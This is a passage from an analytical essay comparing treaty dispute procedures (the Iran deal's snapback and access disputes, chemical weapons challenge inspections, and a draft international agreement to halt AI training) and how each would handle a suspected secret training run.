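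The US negotiators wanted a snapback that Russia and China could not block. *Explaining UN 'Snapback' in the Iran Deal*, which the British defence institute RUSI published days after the agreement, quotes Samantha Power, the American ambassador to the UN, as seeking one that "doesn't require Russian or Chinese support".

The dispute process was much less useful to Iran as a complainant. If Iran accused the United States of keeping sanctions in place and took the case to the UN Security Council, the likely result was more sanctions on Iran. RUSI expected Iran to leave the deal after the first 35 days of the process instead, and worried that this might block the other parties' route to snapback, since only the original complainant could notify the Council. It suggested that one of the powers file a parallel complaint whenever Iran filed one. In a reciprocal AI pause, a penalty that only one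 of the two states could use would probably be unacceptable from the start.

Snapback was also hard to use in moderation. Iran stated in the agreement that it would treat any return of the sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments, so a government that triggered snapback had to assume that it was ending the deal.

### Disputed access to undeclared sites

The members could outvote Iran only on whether inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, should be allowed to visit a place that Iran had never declared to them. The agency first had to give Iran the basis for its concerns and ask for an explanation. If the explanation was not good enough, the agency could request access in writing, with reasons. Iran could propose another way of settling the question.

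Iran and the IAEA had 14 days from the request for access to reach an arrangement. If they failed, Iran was to settle the matter in consultation with the commission. If there was still no agreement, the commission's members would decide, by consensus or "by a vote of 5 or more of its 8 members", how to "advise on the necessary means to resolve the IAEA's concerns". The consultation and the members' decision could together take no more than 7 days. Iran then had 3 days to carry out what the members had advised, so the whole process could last up to 24 days.

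There was no time limit on the questions and explanations that the agency and Iran exchanged before the request, so more than 24 days could pass between the agency's first suspicion and its first visit. If Iran had lost the vote and still refused to let the inspectors in, the other members' remedy was to file a complaint under paragraph 36. At the fastest pace the text allowed, sanctions would have come back 89 days after the request for access.

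The United States, the UK, France, Germany and the EU had exactly the five votes needed for a decision, so together they could decide without Iran, Russia or China. After the United States left, the other four needed at least one of those three to vote with them.

### The complaints of 2018 to 2020

The United States withdrew from the JCPOA on 8 May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. According to Wolters Kluwer, it did so without going through the process the agreement provided. The Joint Commission continued with the other participants, but the United States, whose conduct Iran most wanted to complain about, was no longer a member.

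A year later Iran began to exceed the limits, one step at a time. It argued that it had already used the dispute procedure, citing letters from President Hassan Rouhani to European leaders and a series of ministers' meetings between May 2018 and May 2019. France, Germany and the UK (the E3) answered that Iran had never filed a formal complaint and so had no right to stop meeting its commitments. Curtis and Lincy thought the text favoured the E3, because paragraph 36 requires a party to go to the commission before it can stop meeting its commitments.

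Iran had a second argument from paragraph 26, which does not mention the commission. The paragraph records that Iran "has stated" it would treat the return of US sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments. This wording is weaker than it looks because it reports Iran's position without saying that the other parties accepted it. The American definition of a heavy missile in 1972 was likewise only one side's stated position.

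On 5 January 2020 Iran announced that it would no longer observe any limit on the number of its centrifuges. Nine days later the E3 referred its conduct to the commission. They said they were not joining the US campaign of "maximum pressure" and wanted to preserve the deal. Russia and China still criticised the complaint.

The commission's 15-day deadline never expired. On 24 January Josep Borrell, the EU's High Representative, announced that experts would need longer because the issues were complex. According to a Reuters report that Curtis and Lincy cite, he said in early February that he would "continuously postpone" the deadline, since the aim was to keep the agreement alive. The E3 had a strong reason to accept the delay, because if the dispute reached the Security Council, the United States could veto continued relief and bring back every sanction, which the E3 were trying to avoid.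 They had complained to put pressure on Iran, but that pressure depended on the threat of a referral to the Council that they did not want to make.

Iran filed its own complaint on 3 July 2020 about how the E3 were carrying out the deal. *The Iran Snapback Mechanism* (Berendsen, 2025), a paper by a Dutch officer in an analysis group at US Central Command, records only that the process was eventually suspended.

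In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback even though it had left the deal. It used an argument its lawyers had prepared months before, that the 2015 resolution listed the United States by name among the "JCPOA participants" and nobody had amended the list. Most of the Security Council, including the E3, replied that a state which had announced its withdrawal was no longer a participant. The Council's president took no action on the notice. In September the United States declared that the sanctions were back in force, but most other governments did not treat them as restored. The Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

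This first test of the automatic 30-day clock showed a gap in the resolution. No veto could stop the clock once it had started, but the resolution did not say who would decide whether the government that started it had the right to.

### The European notice of August 2025

From April 2021, the parties negotiated how both the United States and Iran could return to the deal. The coordinator made proposals in March and August 2022, and the E3 say that Iran refused both. The original complaint remained at the same stage of the dispute process.

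In the meantime Iran's programme grew. The agreement had capped enrichment at 3.67%, a level suited to power reactors. By May 2025, according to the E3's letter *Iran nuclear* (2025), Iran was enriching to 60%, which was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and its total stockpile was more than 40 times the limit. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities. Afterwards Iran stopped allowing IAEA inspections, and more than 400 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% was unaccounted for.

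The E3 also faced a deadline. The power to trigger snapback would expire with the 2015 resolution on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. In July 2025 the E3 offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed negotiations, complied with its obligations to the IAEA and addressed the concerns about its enriched uranium. In August they warned that they would trigger snapback if there was no solution by the end of the month.

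They sent their notice on 28 August. The E3 (2025) wrote that each of them was "acting individually in our national capacity", so any one of the three notices could presumably stand alone. This time the Council treated the notice as valid. On 19 September it voted on a draft to continue sanctions relief. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The draft fell five votes short, so no veto was needed.

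A week later Russia and China proposed extending the 2015 resolution for six months, to April 2026. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports the same count, four to nine with two abstentions. Berendsen notes that the E3 had also offered an extension of up to six months, so the two sides disagreed over what Iran should have to do in return. Russia pointed to an agreement on inspections that Iran and the IAEA had signed in Cairo on 9 September. France answered that Iran had still not taken concrete steps to resume cooperation with the agency or to show where the enriched uranium was. The 30 days ended on 27 September, and in the view of the E3 and the United States the sanctions returned that evening.

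### Was the notice valid?

Russia had already made the fullest case against snapback when the E3 sent their notice. Polyanskiy (2025), in *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires*, argued that a participant could notify the Council only after completing every stage of paragraph 36, and that the E3 had not done so. The commission had never decided to activate the procedure, and in his view it could not have, because the procedure had serious gaps. Paragraph 36 does not say what starts the countdown, whether the days are calendar days or working days, how a dispute moves from one stage to the next, or what happens to the parties' obligations in the meantime. He said participants had noticed these gaps in 2020 but never filled them.

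His second argument was that the E3 had broken the deal themselves. They had gone along with American sanctions, and on 18 October 2023 they had kept European sanctions that the timetable required them to lift. He cited an opinion of the International Court of Justice to argue that a party can't claim rights under an agreement while failing to meet its own obligations. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the notice "null, void", and added that it was bad faith to punish Iran just after a former participant had bombed its nuclear sites. Both governments described Iran's own breaches as lawful responses to the US withdrawal. China also blamed the crisis on the United States.

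The E3 relied first on the wording of the resolution. The British representative told the Council that it required only a notification by a participant of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The E3 also argued that they had exhausted the procedure. They said that they had activated it on 14 January 2020 and that the coordinator had confirmed this the same day. They added that the commission had met several times, including at ministerial level, and that the talks had gone on far longer than paragraph 36 required. The E3 also wrote that they had kept implementing their own commitments and had set up a special channel for trade with Iran.

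The E3 have the better argument about activating the procedure. Paragraph 36 says that a participant "could refer the issue", and it doesn't require the commission's permission. If activation needed consensus, Iran could have blocked every complaint against itself. Polyanskiy's letter is also inconsistent, stating that the procedure could not be set in motion and, a page later, that Iran had "exhausted all recourses under paragraph 36".

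The British reading goes too far in the other direction. Paragraph 37 of the agreement requires the notice to describe the complainant's "good-faith efforts" to exhaust the dispute process, so a bare statement of belief can't be enough. The E3 had made such efforts in 2020, but Iran's programme was much smaller then, and they did not start the process again after it grew. Berendsen concludes that they bypassed the preliminary steps in order to act before the October deadline. That seems too harsh, because the breaches of 2020 had never stopped and the Advisory Board, which the E3 left out of their own account of the process, was optional.

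The complaint about the European sanctions is harder to dismiss. Paragraph 36 allows a complainant to stop performing some of its commitments, and the E3 could have defended keeping the sanctions on that ground. Instead, they claimed in their letter that they had complied continuously.

Iran now accused the E3 of skipping the formal steps, as the E3 had accused Iran five years earlier. The agreement gave no one the authority to rule on either accusation. Each member of the Security Council applied its own reading, and the vote on 19 September decided what the Council would do but not which side was right.

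### Sanctions that two permanent members do not recognise

Russia's representative told the Council in September 2025 that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Russia and China have held to that position. In their view, the 2015 resolution expired on schedule on 18 October 2025 and the old sanctions ended with it.

A veto couldn't stop snapback, but it could block the steps that came afterwards. The old sanctions resolutions had a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to investigate violations, and both needed Council decisions to work. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* describes a March 2026 meeting where Russia and China objected even to holding the discussion. The Council overruled them by eleven votes to two, because vetoes don't apply to procedural questions, but the committee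 still had no chair.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council over nuclear non-compliance (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). About a week later, on 17 September, the United States asked the Council to extend the expert panel's mandate for a year. The vote was again eleven to two, but this time the two votes against, from Russia and China, were vetoes. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026), the two countries had already rejected eight candidates for the panel, so it had not been able to begin work.

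After the veto, Britain insisted that the sanctions remained in force and bound every UN member. That is legally true if the snapback was valid, but in practice governments now decide for themselves whether to apply the sanctions, and no UN experts are checking whether they do. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, in The Times of Israel, reports that at the time of the veto a war in Iran was more than six months old and had reached a stalemate.

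### Settlement, delay or exit?

None of the complaints led to a settlement. The two most damaging departures from the deal, by the United States in 2018 and by Iran from 2019, happened outside the formal procedure, though Iran said it had first gone through an informal version. A government that has decided to leave has little reason to wait 35 days for the procedure to finish. The deadlines could bind only governments that wanted to stay, and in 2020 those governments wanted more time.

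The parties could extend the time limits by consensus, and this led to delay. The text would have allowed the E3's complaint to go to the Security Council after 35 days, but it went there after 2,053. The delay had some merit at first, because a quick snapback in 2020 would probably have ended the deal, while waiting left something for a new US administration to negotiate about in 2021. If Iran had accepted the 2022 proposals, the long extension would look like good judgement.

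Iran could keep advancing its program during a dispute, because paragraph 36 did not require it to pause the disputed activities in the meantime. In January 2020 the E3 warned that some of Iran's steps had "non-reversible" consequences. Their complaint then stayed open while Iran went on to enrich uranium to 60% and install thousands of advanced centrifuges. As with the Soviet missile tests, the engineers would keep what they had learned even if the centrifuges were destroyed.

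Two deadlines that nobody could extend alone, the expiry of the resolution and then the 30-day clock, led to more movement in three months than the commission had achieved in the previous three years: an offer of extension, the Cairo agreement and direct talks between France and Iran's president. This was still too little, partly because the E3 would lose their only strong penalty if they didn't act before 18 October. That made them hurry, but it also gave Iran a reason to hold out until the threat ended for good.

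## How do chemical weapons challenge inspections work, and why have states avoided them?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which now has 193 members, has banned governments from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons since April 1997. Under its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can have international inspectors sent to any place in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The convention sets most of the time limits for these "challenge inspections" in hours, whereas a dispute over access under the Iran nuclear deal could keep inspectors out of a suspicious site for up to 24 days. No government is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection, though at least one draft AI agreement uses them as a model.

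The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, administers the treaty. All members belong to its Conference, and 41 of them sit on its Executive Council. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General employs the inspectors. The main difference from the US–Soviet and Iranian commissions is that the inspectors who establish the facts do not work for either side in the dispute.

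### Questions before inspectors

A government with doubts about another member can start by asking it directly. That member must reply within 10 days with enough information to answer the doubt and an explanation of how the information does so. In the Standing Consultative Commission, providing such information was voluntary.

The complainant can also send its question through the Executive Council, which forwards it to the accused state within 24 hours. The accused state again has 10 days to reply, and the Council has another 24 hours to pass the reply to the complainant, so the first exchange should take no more than 12 days. If the complainant finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for more. The Council may then have the Director-General appoint experts to study the available information and report on the facts. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the complainant can call for a special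 session of the Council, which can recommend measures.

The complainant can ask for a special session of the full Conference if the doubt remains 60 days after the request to the Council, or sooner if it thinks the matter is urgent. An accused state can also ask the Council to help clear up a suspicion about its own conduct.

Members disagree about whether a complainant must go through these steps before it requests an inspection. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that China, Iran and Russia have said it must, while the European Union has said it need not. The EU has the better case. Under Article IX, members "should, whenever possible" try consultation first, "without prejudice to" the right to an inspection, and the negotiators dropped an earlier draft that said "shall". Asking first also warns a guilty government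 to start removing evidence.

### From the request to the report

The detailed timetable is in an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The annexes bind members as fully as the articles do, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

The complainant sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. The request must name the state to be inspected, the airport or other point of entry, the type of site and the rule the complainant thinks the state has broken. It must also include the information behind the concern. The complainant can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive.

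The Council can then stop the inspection within 12 hours if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. Neither the complainant nor the accused state may vote, but because the majority is a share of the whole Council, every missing vote favours the inspection, including those of diplomats who are out of town or still waiting for instructions. Snapback later used the same device.

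| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Council can stop the inspection | 12 hours after receiving the request |
| Host learns which site the team will inspect | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the team's arrival in the country |
| Team reaches the edge of the site | 36 hours after arrival, or 24 if the host had declared the site to the OPCW |
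| Team gets inside | 108 hours after arrival |
| Inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the team returns to base |
| Draft final report goes to the host for comment | 20 days after the inspection |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection |

Much of the 108 hours is for negotiating the perimeter of the area that inspectors may search. A host that objects to the complainant's perimeter can propose another, which must contain the whole original area. If the two sides still disagree after 24 hours, the host takes the inspectors to the perimeter it proposed, and negotiations continue there. If they haven't agreed after another 72 hours, the host's perimeter becomes final. A host that uses all its time can therefore keep inspectors outside for four and a half days after they land, or five days after it learned where they were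 going.

In *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tucker (2002) describes how 28 experts from eight countries worked through an invented case. The fictional government received a legitimate request and broke few clear rules, but insisted on taking the full 108 hours. The complainant sent its request early on a Monday, and the inspectors entered the site before dawn the following Sunday. The US Defense Department regarded the 108 hours as an absolute right, although others disputed this.

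During the wait, inspectors watch the exits. They may log, photograph and search departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars. In one practice inspection at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at a change of shift, and the team could concentrate only on tankers and large trucks carrying drums, so someone could have taken incriminating documents out by car. Before the team reaches the site, the host does the recording, and according to Tucker the OPCW thought this arrangement had no credibility.

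Once inside, the team interviews staff, examines records and takes samples. The Technical Secretariat estimated that it could collect and analyse only about five to seven samples on site in the time allowed. The team then reports what it found and how far the host cooperated, but does not rule on whether the host broke the treaty.

The Executive Council must consider whether there was a breach and whether the complainant abused its right to request an inspection. A complainant that abused this right may have to pay some of the inspection's costs. If the Council finds a breach, it can demand a remedy and recommend penalties to the Conference.

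### What a host may cover and what it must still show

Most sites that might hide a chemical weapon also contain legitimate secrets. Managed access rules let inspectors check such a site while its owner shields anything unrelated to chemical weapons. The owner of a data centre would want similar rules.

Suppose the suspected site is a company laboratory that is developing a new pesticide. The host may clear papers from the desks, cover equipment and log off the computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It may also let inspectors choose and enter only some of the rooms, or in exceptional cases let only one inspector into a room.

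In return, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the host to make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. The host could lift part of a cover to show inspectors that the machine underneath is not a reactor for nerve agents, or let them look into a closed room from the doorway. It may protect national security, but not as an excuse to conceal a breach.

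These rules leave room for abuse. In the experts' invented case, the host let the inspectors into only 5 of a laboratory's 15 rooms and made them pick the rooms by number. If one room had contained forbidden work, they would have had a two-in-three chance of missing it. The team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area down a hallway, but the host refused to open it because the team hadn't picked its number. Several participants thought the team should have walked through the whole building with the doors open before choosing five rooms. Random selection works best when the rooms look alike and serve the same purpose, as in a row of storage bunkers.

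Restrictions on chemical analysis can also hide too much. At the strictest setting, the OPCW's software reports only whether a sample contains a chemical from the treaty's list of the most dangerous agents, without naming it. Unlisted agents would not show up. This was a serious gap, because members began adding the Novichok nerve agents to the lists only after an attacker used one in England in 2018.

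Britain had more encouraging results from four years of practice inspections at its own government sites. A Foreign Office expert told the workshop that inspectors could be given at least some access to any building, however sensitive. He added that hosts had to prepare carefully, and that inspectors grew suspicious of a host who seemed too helpful.

### What governments did instead

*Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) found that no member had ever requested a challenge inspection. Trapp had advised the treaty's negotiators and worked at the OPCW for 13 years. No later request is publicly known as of October 2026. A secret one seems unlikely, since requests go to the entire Executive Council and the experts at the 2002 workshop expected news of a request to leak.

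States have accused each other of breaches without requesting challenge inspections. In 2000 the United States publicly alleged that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and held thousands of tons of chemical agent, which Iran denied. In January 2002 John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that challenge inspections might sometimes be the best way to resolve such concerns, but the United States did not request one. Cuba accused the United States of a breach at the US base at Guantanamo Bay, but it did not request an inspection either.

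Syria was a much harder case. It joined the treaty in September 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and under threat of Western air strikes. A joint OPCW-UN mission eliminated Syria's declared stockpile. But by 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks and growing doubts about whether Syria had declared everything.

The Director-General responded with two bodies that the treaty does not mention. The Fact-Finding Mission investigated whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. The Declaration Assessment Team looked for gaps in what Syria had declared. Both worked with the Syrian government's consent. The Executive Council had already authorised the OPCW to inspect any site that a member linked to Syria's weapons programme, and the Council could not stop an inspection once a member had named a site. No member used that right either.

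In 2015 the UN Security Council created another body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify those responsible. When it blamed Syrian forces for some of the attacks, Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018 OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation investigate responsibility itself, and the Technical Secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team. In April 2020 the team named the Syrian air force in its first report, and a year later the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights.

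Russia's accusers also chose alternatives to a challenge inspection. After the Novichok attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain opened a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the poison. Britain also demanded an explanation from Moscow, but Trapp notes that it did not follow the procedure in Article IX. British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian weapons programme but did not formally raise it at the OPCW as a breach.

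In October 2021, Britain and 44 other members used Article IX to send Russia formal questions about Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who was poisoned with a Novichok agent in August 2020. Russia replied within days, meeting the ten-day deadline. It denied any breach and put its own questions to several Western governments. The members that had asked called the answer inadequate but did not request an inspection, and the text did not require anyone to decide whether the answer was good enough.

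### Testing the explanations

An inspection that finds nothing can leave the complainant worse off. The accused government can claim that inspectors have cleared it, even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. Tucker thought a team was unlikely to find filled munitions and might at best discover a suspicious pattern of anomalies.

Barzah, a Syrian research centre near Damascus, shows how this can happen. In 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections there twice a year. These were not challenge inspections, and the OPCW gave Syria ten days' notice of the first one. Syria then postponed it on security grounds, and the inspectors visited more than five weeks after the notice. In November 2017, on a later visit, inspectors found no listed chemicals and saw nothing inconsistent with the treaty. Five months after that, the United States, Britain and France attacked the centre with missiles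 because they believed it was part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. Syria could cite the inspections in its defence, but its accusers were not persuaded. Greengarden points out that the treaty does not limit the number of requests, so a complainant could try again. But after an inspection that found nothing, the complainant would have more difficulty showing that it was not abusing the right.

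Fear of exposing intelligence probably explains the lack of a challenge inspection in Iran better than in Syria. A state requesting an inspection has to give the basis for its concern. It can leave out its sources, but secrets are hard to keep among the 41 governments on the Council. Greengarden cites Tucker's suggestion that this fear held the United States back over Iran. In Syria, by contrast, victims had posted thousands of videos of attacks online. Those videos did not show where Syria kept its weapons, but the United States revealed which buildings it suspected when it bombed Barzah. It could have named them in an inspection request a week earlier with little extra risk to its sources.

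A government that requests an inspection also has to expect a request against itself. Greengarden proposes that several governments file together so that none stands out as a target, and he expects the Executive Council to block any retaliatory request as frivolous. The voting rule makes that doubtful. He argues that 11 sympathetic members would be enough to stop the Council from blocking a request against Syria, but the same number could protect a Syrian request against the United States. Retaliation is therefore a real possibility, though managed access should limit the damage to a government that has nothing illegal to hide.

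The potential diplomatic damage from requesting a challenge inspection has grown over time. The negotiators meant these inspections to be a normal part of checking compliance, but after only five years the experts at the workshop agreed that this description no longer fit. Many governments would take a request as an insult if it came without private talks first. Each year without a request makes the first one a more serious accusation, which gives governments another reason to avoid it.

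Trapp writes that members feared the political risks of a formal inspection and worried that a failed one could damage the procedure itself. Milder tools were easier to agree on, and in Syria they did produce findings. But members had never negotiated rules for these tools, so the teams depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would accept. This made it easier for both governments to attack the findings as biased.

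None of these explanations is enough alone, and governments rarely give their reasons in public. For Syria, the fear of finding nothing and the availability of other tools seem to have mattered most. A simpler explanation is also that even a successful inspection might have achieved very little, and governments that expected this had little reason to accept the risks. When the Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed Syria, the Executive Council considered rival proposals but could not agree on any action, and Russia could veto penalties in the Security Council.

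### Can an unused right still deter?

Bolton called challenge inspections a deterrent to would-be violators. They could deter governments even if no one has ever used them, but there would be no cases to point to, because the weapons plants would never have been built. A government planning a secret plant has to assume that inspectors could arrive with 12 hours' notice and be inside within five days. It must hide the work or be ready to remove it, which makes cheating slower and more expensive. Five days may not be enough to remove every trace. Greengarden mentions a forensic team that found sarin and mustard gas in an Iraqi Kurdish village more than four years after an air attack.

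The opposing view is that the threat of an inspection stops working once nobody expects one to happen. In 2002, some officials and analysts already feared that the procedure would lose its credibility unless members used it soon. Greengarden agrees, and quotes Tucker's warning that the longer members waited, the more proof others would demand from the first member to request an inspection. Syria is the obvious example of failed deterrence, since it went on using chemical weapons after joining, but it is an imperfect test because challenge inspections are best suited to finding secret production and storage. The Syrian government was willing to use gas on its own towns in front of cameras, so it was not relying on secrecy alone.

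A rough calculation supports the sceptics. In Gan's model, a 32% chance of timely detection was enough to deter cheating at the start of an AI pause. If inspections were the only means of detection and found proof half the time when a state was cheating, the other state would have to request one in about 64% of all cases of cheating to reach that 32%. No chemical weapons accusation is known to have led to a request in 29 years, so few governments would put the probability of a request that high.

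The workshop participants thought one or two challenge inspections a year would keep the system healthy, because a request would no longer seem extraordinary. Some also wanted to reduce the evidence a government needs before requesting an inspection, but expected many members to object. Negotiators of an AI pause could avoid that problem by requiring each side to carry out a fixed number of short-notice inspections every year, starting before either has reason to accuse the other.

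## What dispute procedures do draft AI agreements contain?

Researchers, not governments, wrote the known draft agreements for halting AI training. The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has the most detailed dispute procedure. They offer it as an example for governments to negotiate over and call many of its numbers guesses. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a *Summary* in May 2026 that still presents the draft's fifteen articles.

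The dispute clauses in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues are partly based on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accused state must answer questions by a deadline, and a council can send inspectors at short notice. The convention's voting rule makes an inspection hard to block, but under the draft an inspection goes ahead only if every council member agrees.

### The council and its voting rule

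Article III of the draft creates an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Other states could join later. The Council could invite some non-members to debate a case, but only members decide. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council, run by a Director-General, tracks chips and coordinates monitoring. It must share everything it learns with the US and Chinese governments, and each Council member can veto its decisions.

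Article III requires "consensus among members" for all "proactive Executive Council decisions". The draft does not define "proactive", and the article makes no exception for a member accused of a breach. A lawyer could argue that a ruling on a complaint is reactive and so needs no consensus. That would not help the complainant much, because the article provides no other way to reach a decision, and in a council of two even a simple majority requires both votes. The argument would not apply to inspections, for which Article X expressly requires consensus.

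Scher and colleagues kept the Council small because they think the United States and China will dominate any AI agreement anyway, and because a smaller group can change the rules faster. They also expect each government to insist on checking the other's compliance for itself.

### From a complaint to a penalty

Under Article XI, any party can raise a concern about possible non-compliance or an "ambiguous" situation, a word also used in the ABM Treaty's clause on complaints. The party notifies the accused state, the Director-General and the Council. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 10 days for an answer, but Scher and colleagues think even 5 may be too long. They do not specify whether the 5 days start with the notice or the acknowledgement, so an accused state could argue that it has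 six and a half days from the notice.

If the answer doesn't resolve the matter, the complainant can ask the Council to "assist in adjudicating and clarifying the concern". The Council must supply any relevant information it has. It can also tell the Technical Body to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a settlement.

The complainant can also request a challenge inspection. Article X requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities", which could come from satellites or from a whistleblower, whom the parties must protect and offer asylum. The Council can ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. If it decides by consensus to call for an inspection, the accused state has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from a party may watch the site and inspect the vehicles and people that leave it, although chemical weapons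 inspectors may not search people.

Both the complainant and the accused state must approve the inspectors, and the Technical Body works with governments to keep lists of acceptable inspectors. Inspectors may carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory, unless the Council changes this limit by consensus. The limit doesn't require any inspections, so the right to request them could go unused, as it has under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

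If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring or restrictions on the offender's AI activities, require the offender to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military force. Scher and colleagues suggest that the Council's recommendations could also go to the UN General Assembly and to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

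### The data centre case under the draft

Suppose State A and State B, the rivals in the data centre case, are the Council's two members, and A still suspects B of secretly training there.

Under this draft, A would have more to go on than satellite images. The draft covers every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, so B would have had to declare the site, give 14 days' notice of the chip delivery and wait for the Technical Body's approval. If B skipped any of these steps, A could prove a breach without knowing what the chips were doing. If B followed the rules, the site would be under continuous monitoring, perhaps by resident inspectors, cameras, power meters and repeat runs of the work B had declared.

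Suppose these checks leave A unsure whether B is adjusting an existing model at night, and A files a complaint. For models that predate the agreement, the draft limits this kind of training to 10^23 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s running at half their peak speed would exceed that in less than six hours.

| Stage | Time limit | How B could hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| B acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | Miss the deadline, in breach of the agreement |
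| B explains what the site is doing | 5 days | Give an answer that A cannot check |
| The Council approves a challenge inspection | None | Vote no |
| Inspectors enter the site | 24 hours after the Council's call | Reject the proposed inspectors, or bar the gate in breach of the agreement |
| The Council decides whether B broke the agreement | None | Vote no |
| The Council chooses a penalty | None | Vote no |

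B could therefore meet every deadline and still end the case by voting against the inspection. This would not violate the agreement, because members are free to withhold consent. Even if B let the inspectors in and they found a forbidden run, the Council could not rule against B without B's vote.

The draft includes some ways to stop the chips without starting at the Council. If the Technical Body concludes that its methods can't show whether chips are doing forbidden work, the chips' owner must switch them off. The Technical Body can also pause an approved training run that produces worrying capabilities. Either measure might work as a standstill for B, but B can veto the Technical Body's decisions. A third rule obliges any party that discovers a run above the limit to report and halt it. That would help if a company in B had broken the law without its government's knowledge, but not if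 the government had ordered the run. Article XI does not require A or B to hold back while the complaint is open.

A does have some leverage. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so A could refuse to approve any of B's runs until it got a better answer. B could do the same to A. This deadlock would stop legal training on both sides while a secret run in B continued.

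The procedure looks much stronger against a country outside the Council. If the United States and China both suspected such a country, they could order an inspection within hours, and the accused government would have no vote. But the two Council members are the countries most likely to cheat. In a talk about an earlier draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) worried that both countries might hide chips from the monitors and set up secret projects with some of their best scientists.

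### Acting before a ruling

If B blocks the Council, A can turn to Article XII, which allows a party to take Protective Actions when there is "credible evidence" that a state is working towards artificial superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The listed actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

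Under Article II, the parties assume that any state exceeding the training limits without authorisation aims to build superintelligence, so A would not need to show that B had that aim. Evidence of a single oversized run would be enough, and A would decide for itself whether that evidence was credible.

The draft describes Protective Actions as a last resort. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", A should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. These examples don't include the dispute procedure, although Article I commits the parties to that procedure to minimise unnecessary Protective Actions. A could also skip these measures by calling almost any suspected training run time-sensitive, because the run might finish within days.

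When A acts, or as soon as security permits, it must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ended, B verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or A itself decides that the threat has passed. All parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or to retaliate against it. An innocent government seems unlikely to keep this promise after a rival has bombed its data centres, and both of the Council's first members have nuclear weapons.

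The Council then reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it was not, the Council can impose the same penalties as for any other violation. B can also file its own complaint, because Article XI covers the misuse of Protective Actions. But the Council cannot condemn the attack unless A agrees, which is the same protection B had earlier. The review has no deadline either.

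Scher and colleagues chose time limits of hours and days in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before acting. They concede that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions that they deem necessary" for their security. The time limits also give governments less reason to wait than they seem to, because they cover B's answers and the opening of the site but not the ruling that A is supposed to wait for.

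There is still a case for writing the threat of force into the agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that deterrence depends on it, that clear incentives deter better than vague ones, and that explicit conditions may prevent some abuse. The threat might also make the Council work better than its voting rule suggests. If B is innocent, an inspection will harm it far less than a cyberattack, so it has good reason to consent even though it is free to refuse. This seems plausible for an ordinary commercial data centre, but less so if the site is also used for secret military work. An innocent B might then refuse too, and A could not tell whether B was protecting its military secrets or hiding a forbidden run.

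### No right to resume training

The draft does not entitle A to restart its own training, whatever B has done. Neither the Council's penalties nor the examples of Protective Actions include resuming training. This follows from Scher and colleagues' view that superintelligence would endanger everyone no matter who built it, so a second forbidden project would only add to the danger. But they expect that leaders might one day weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

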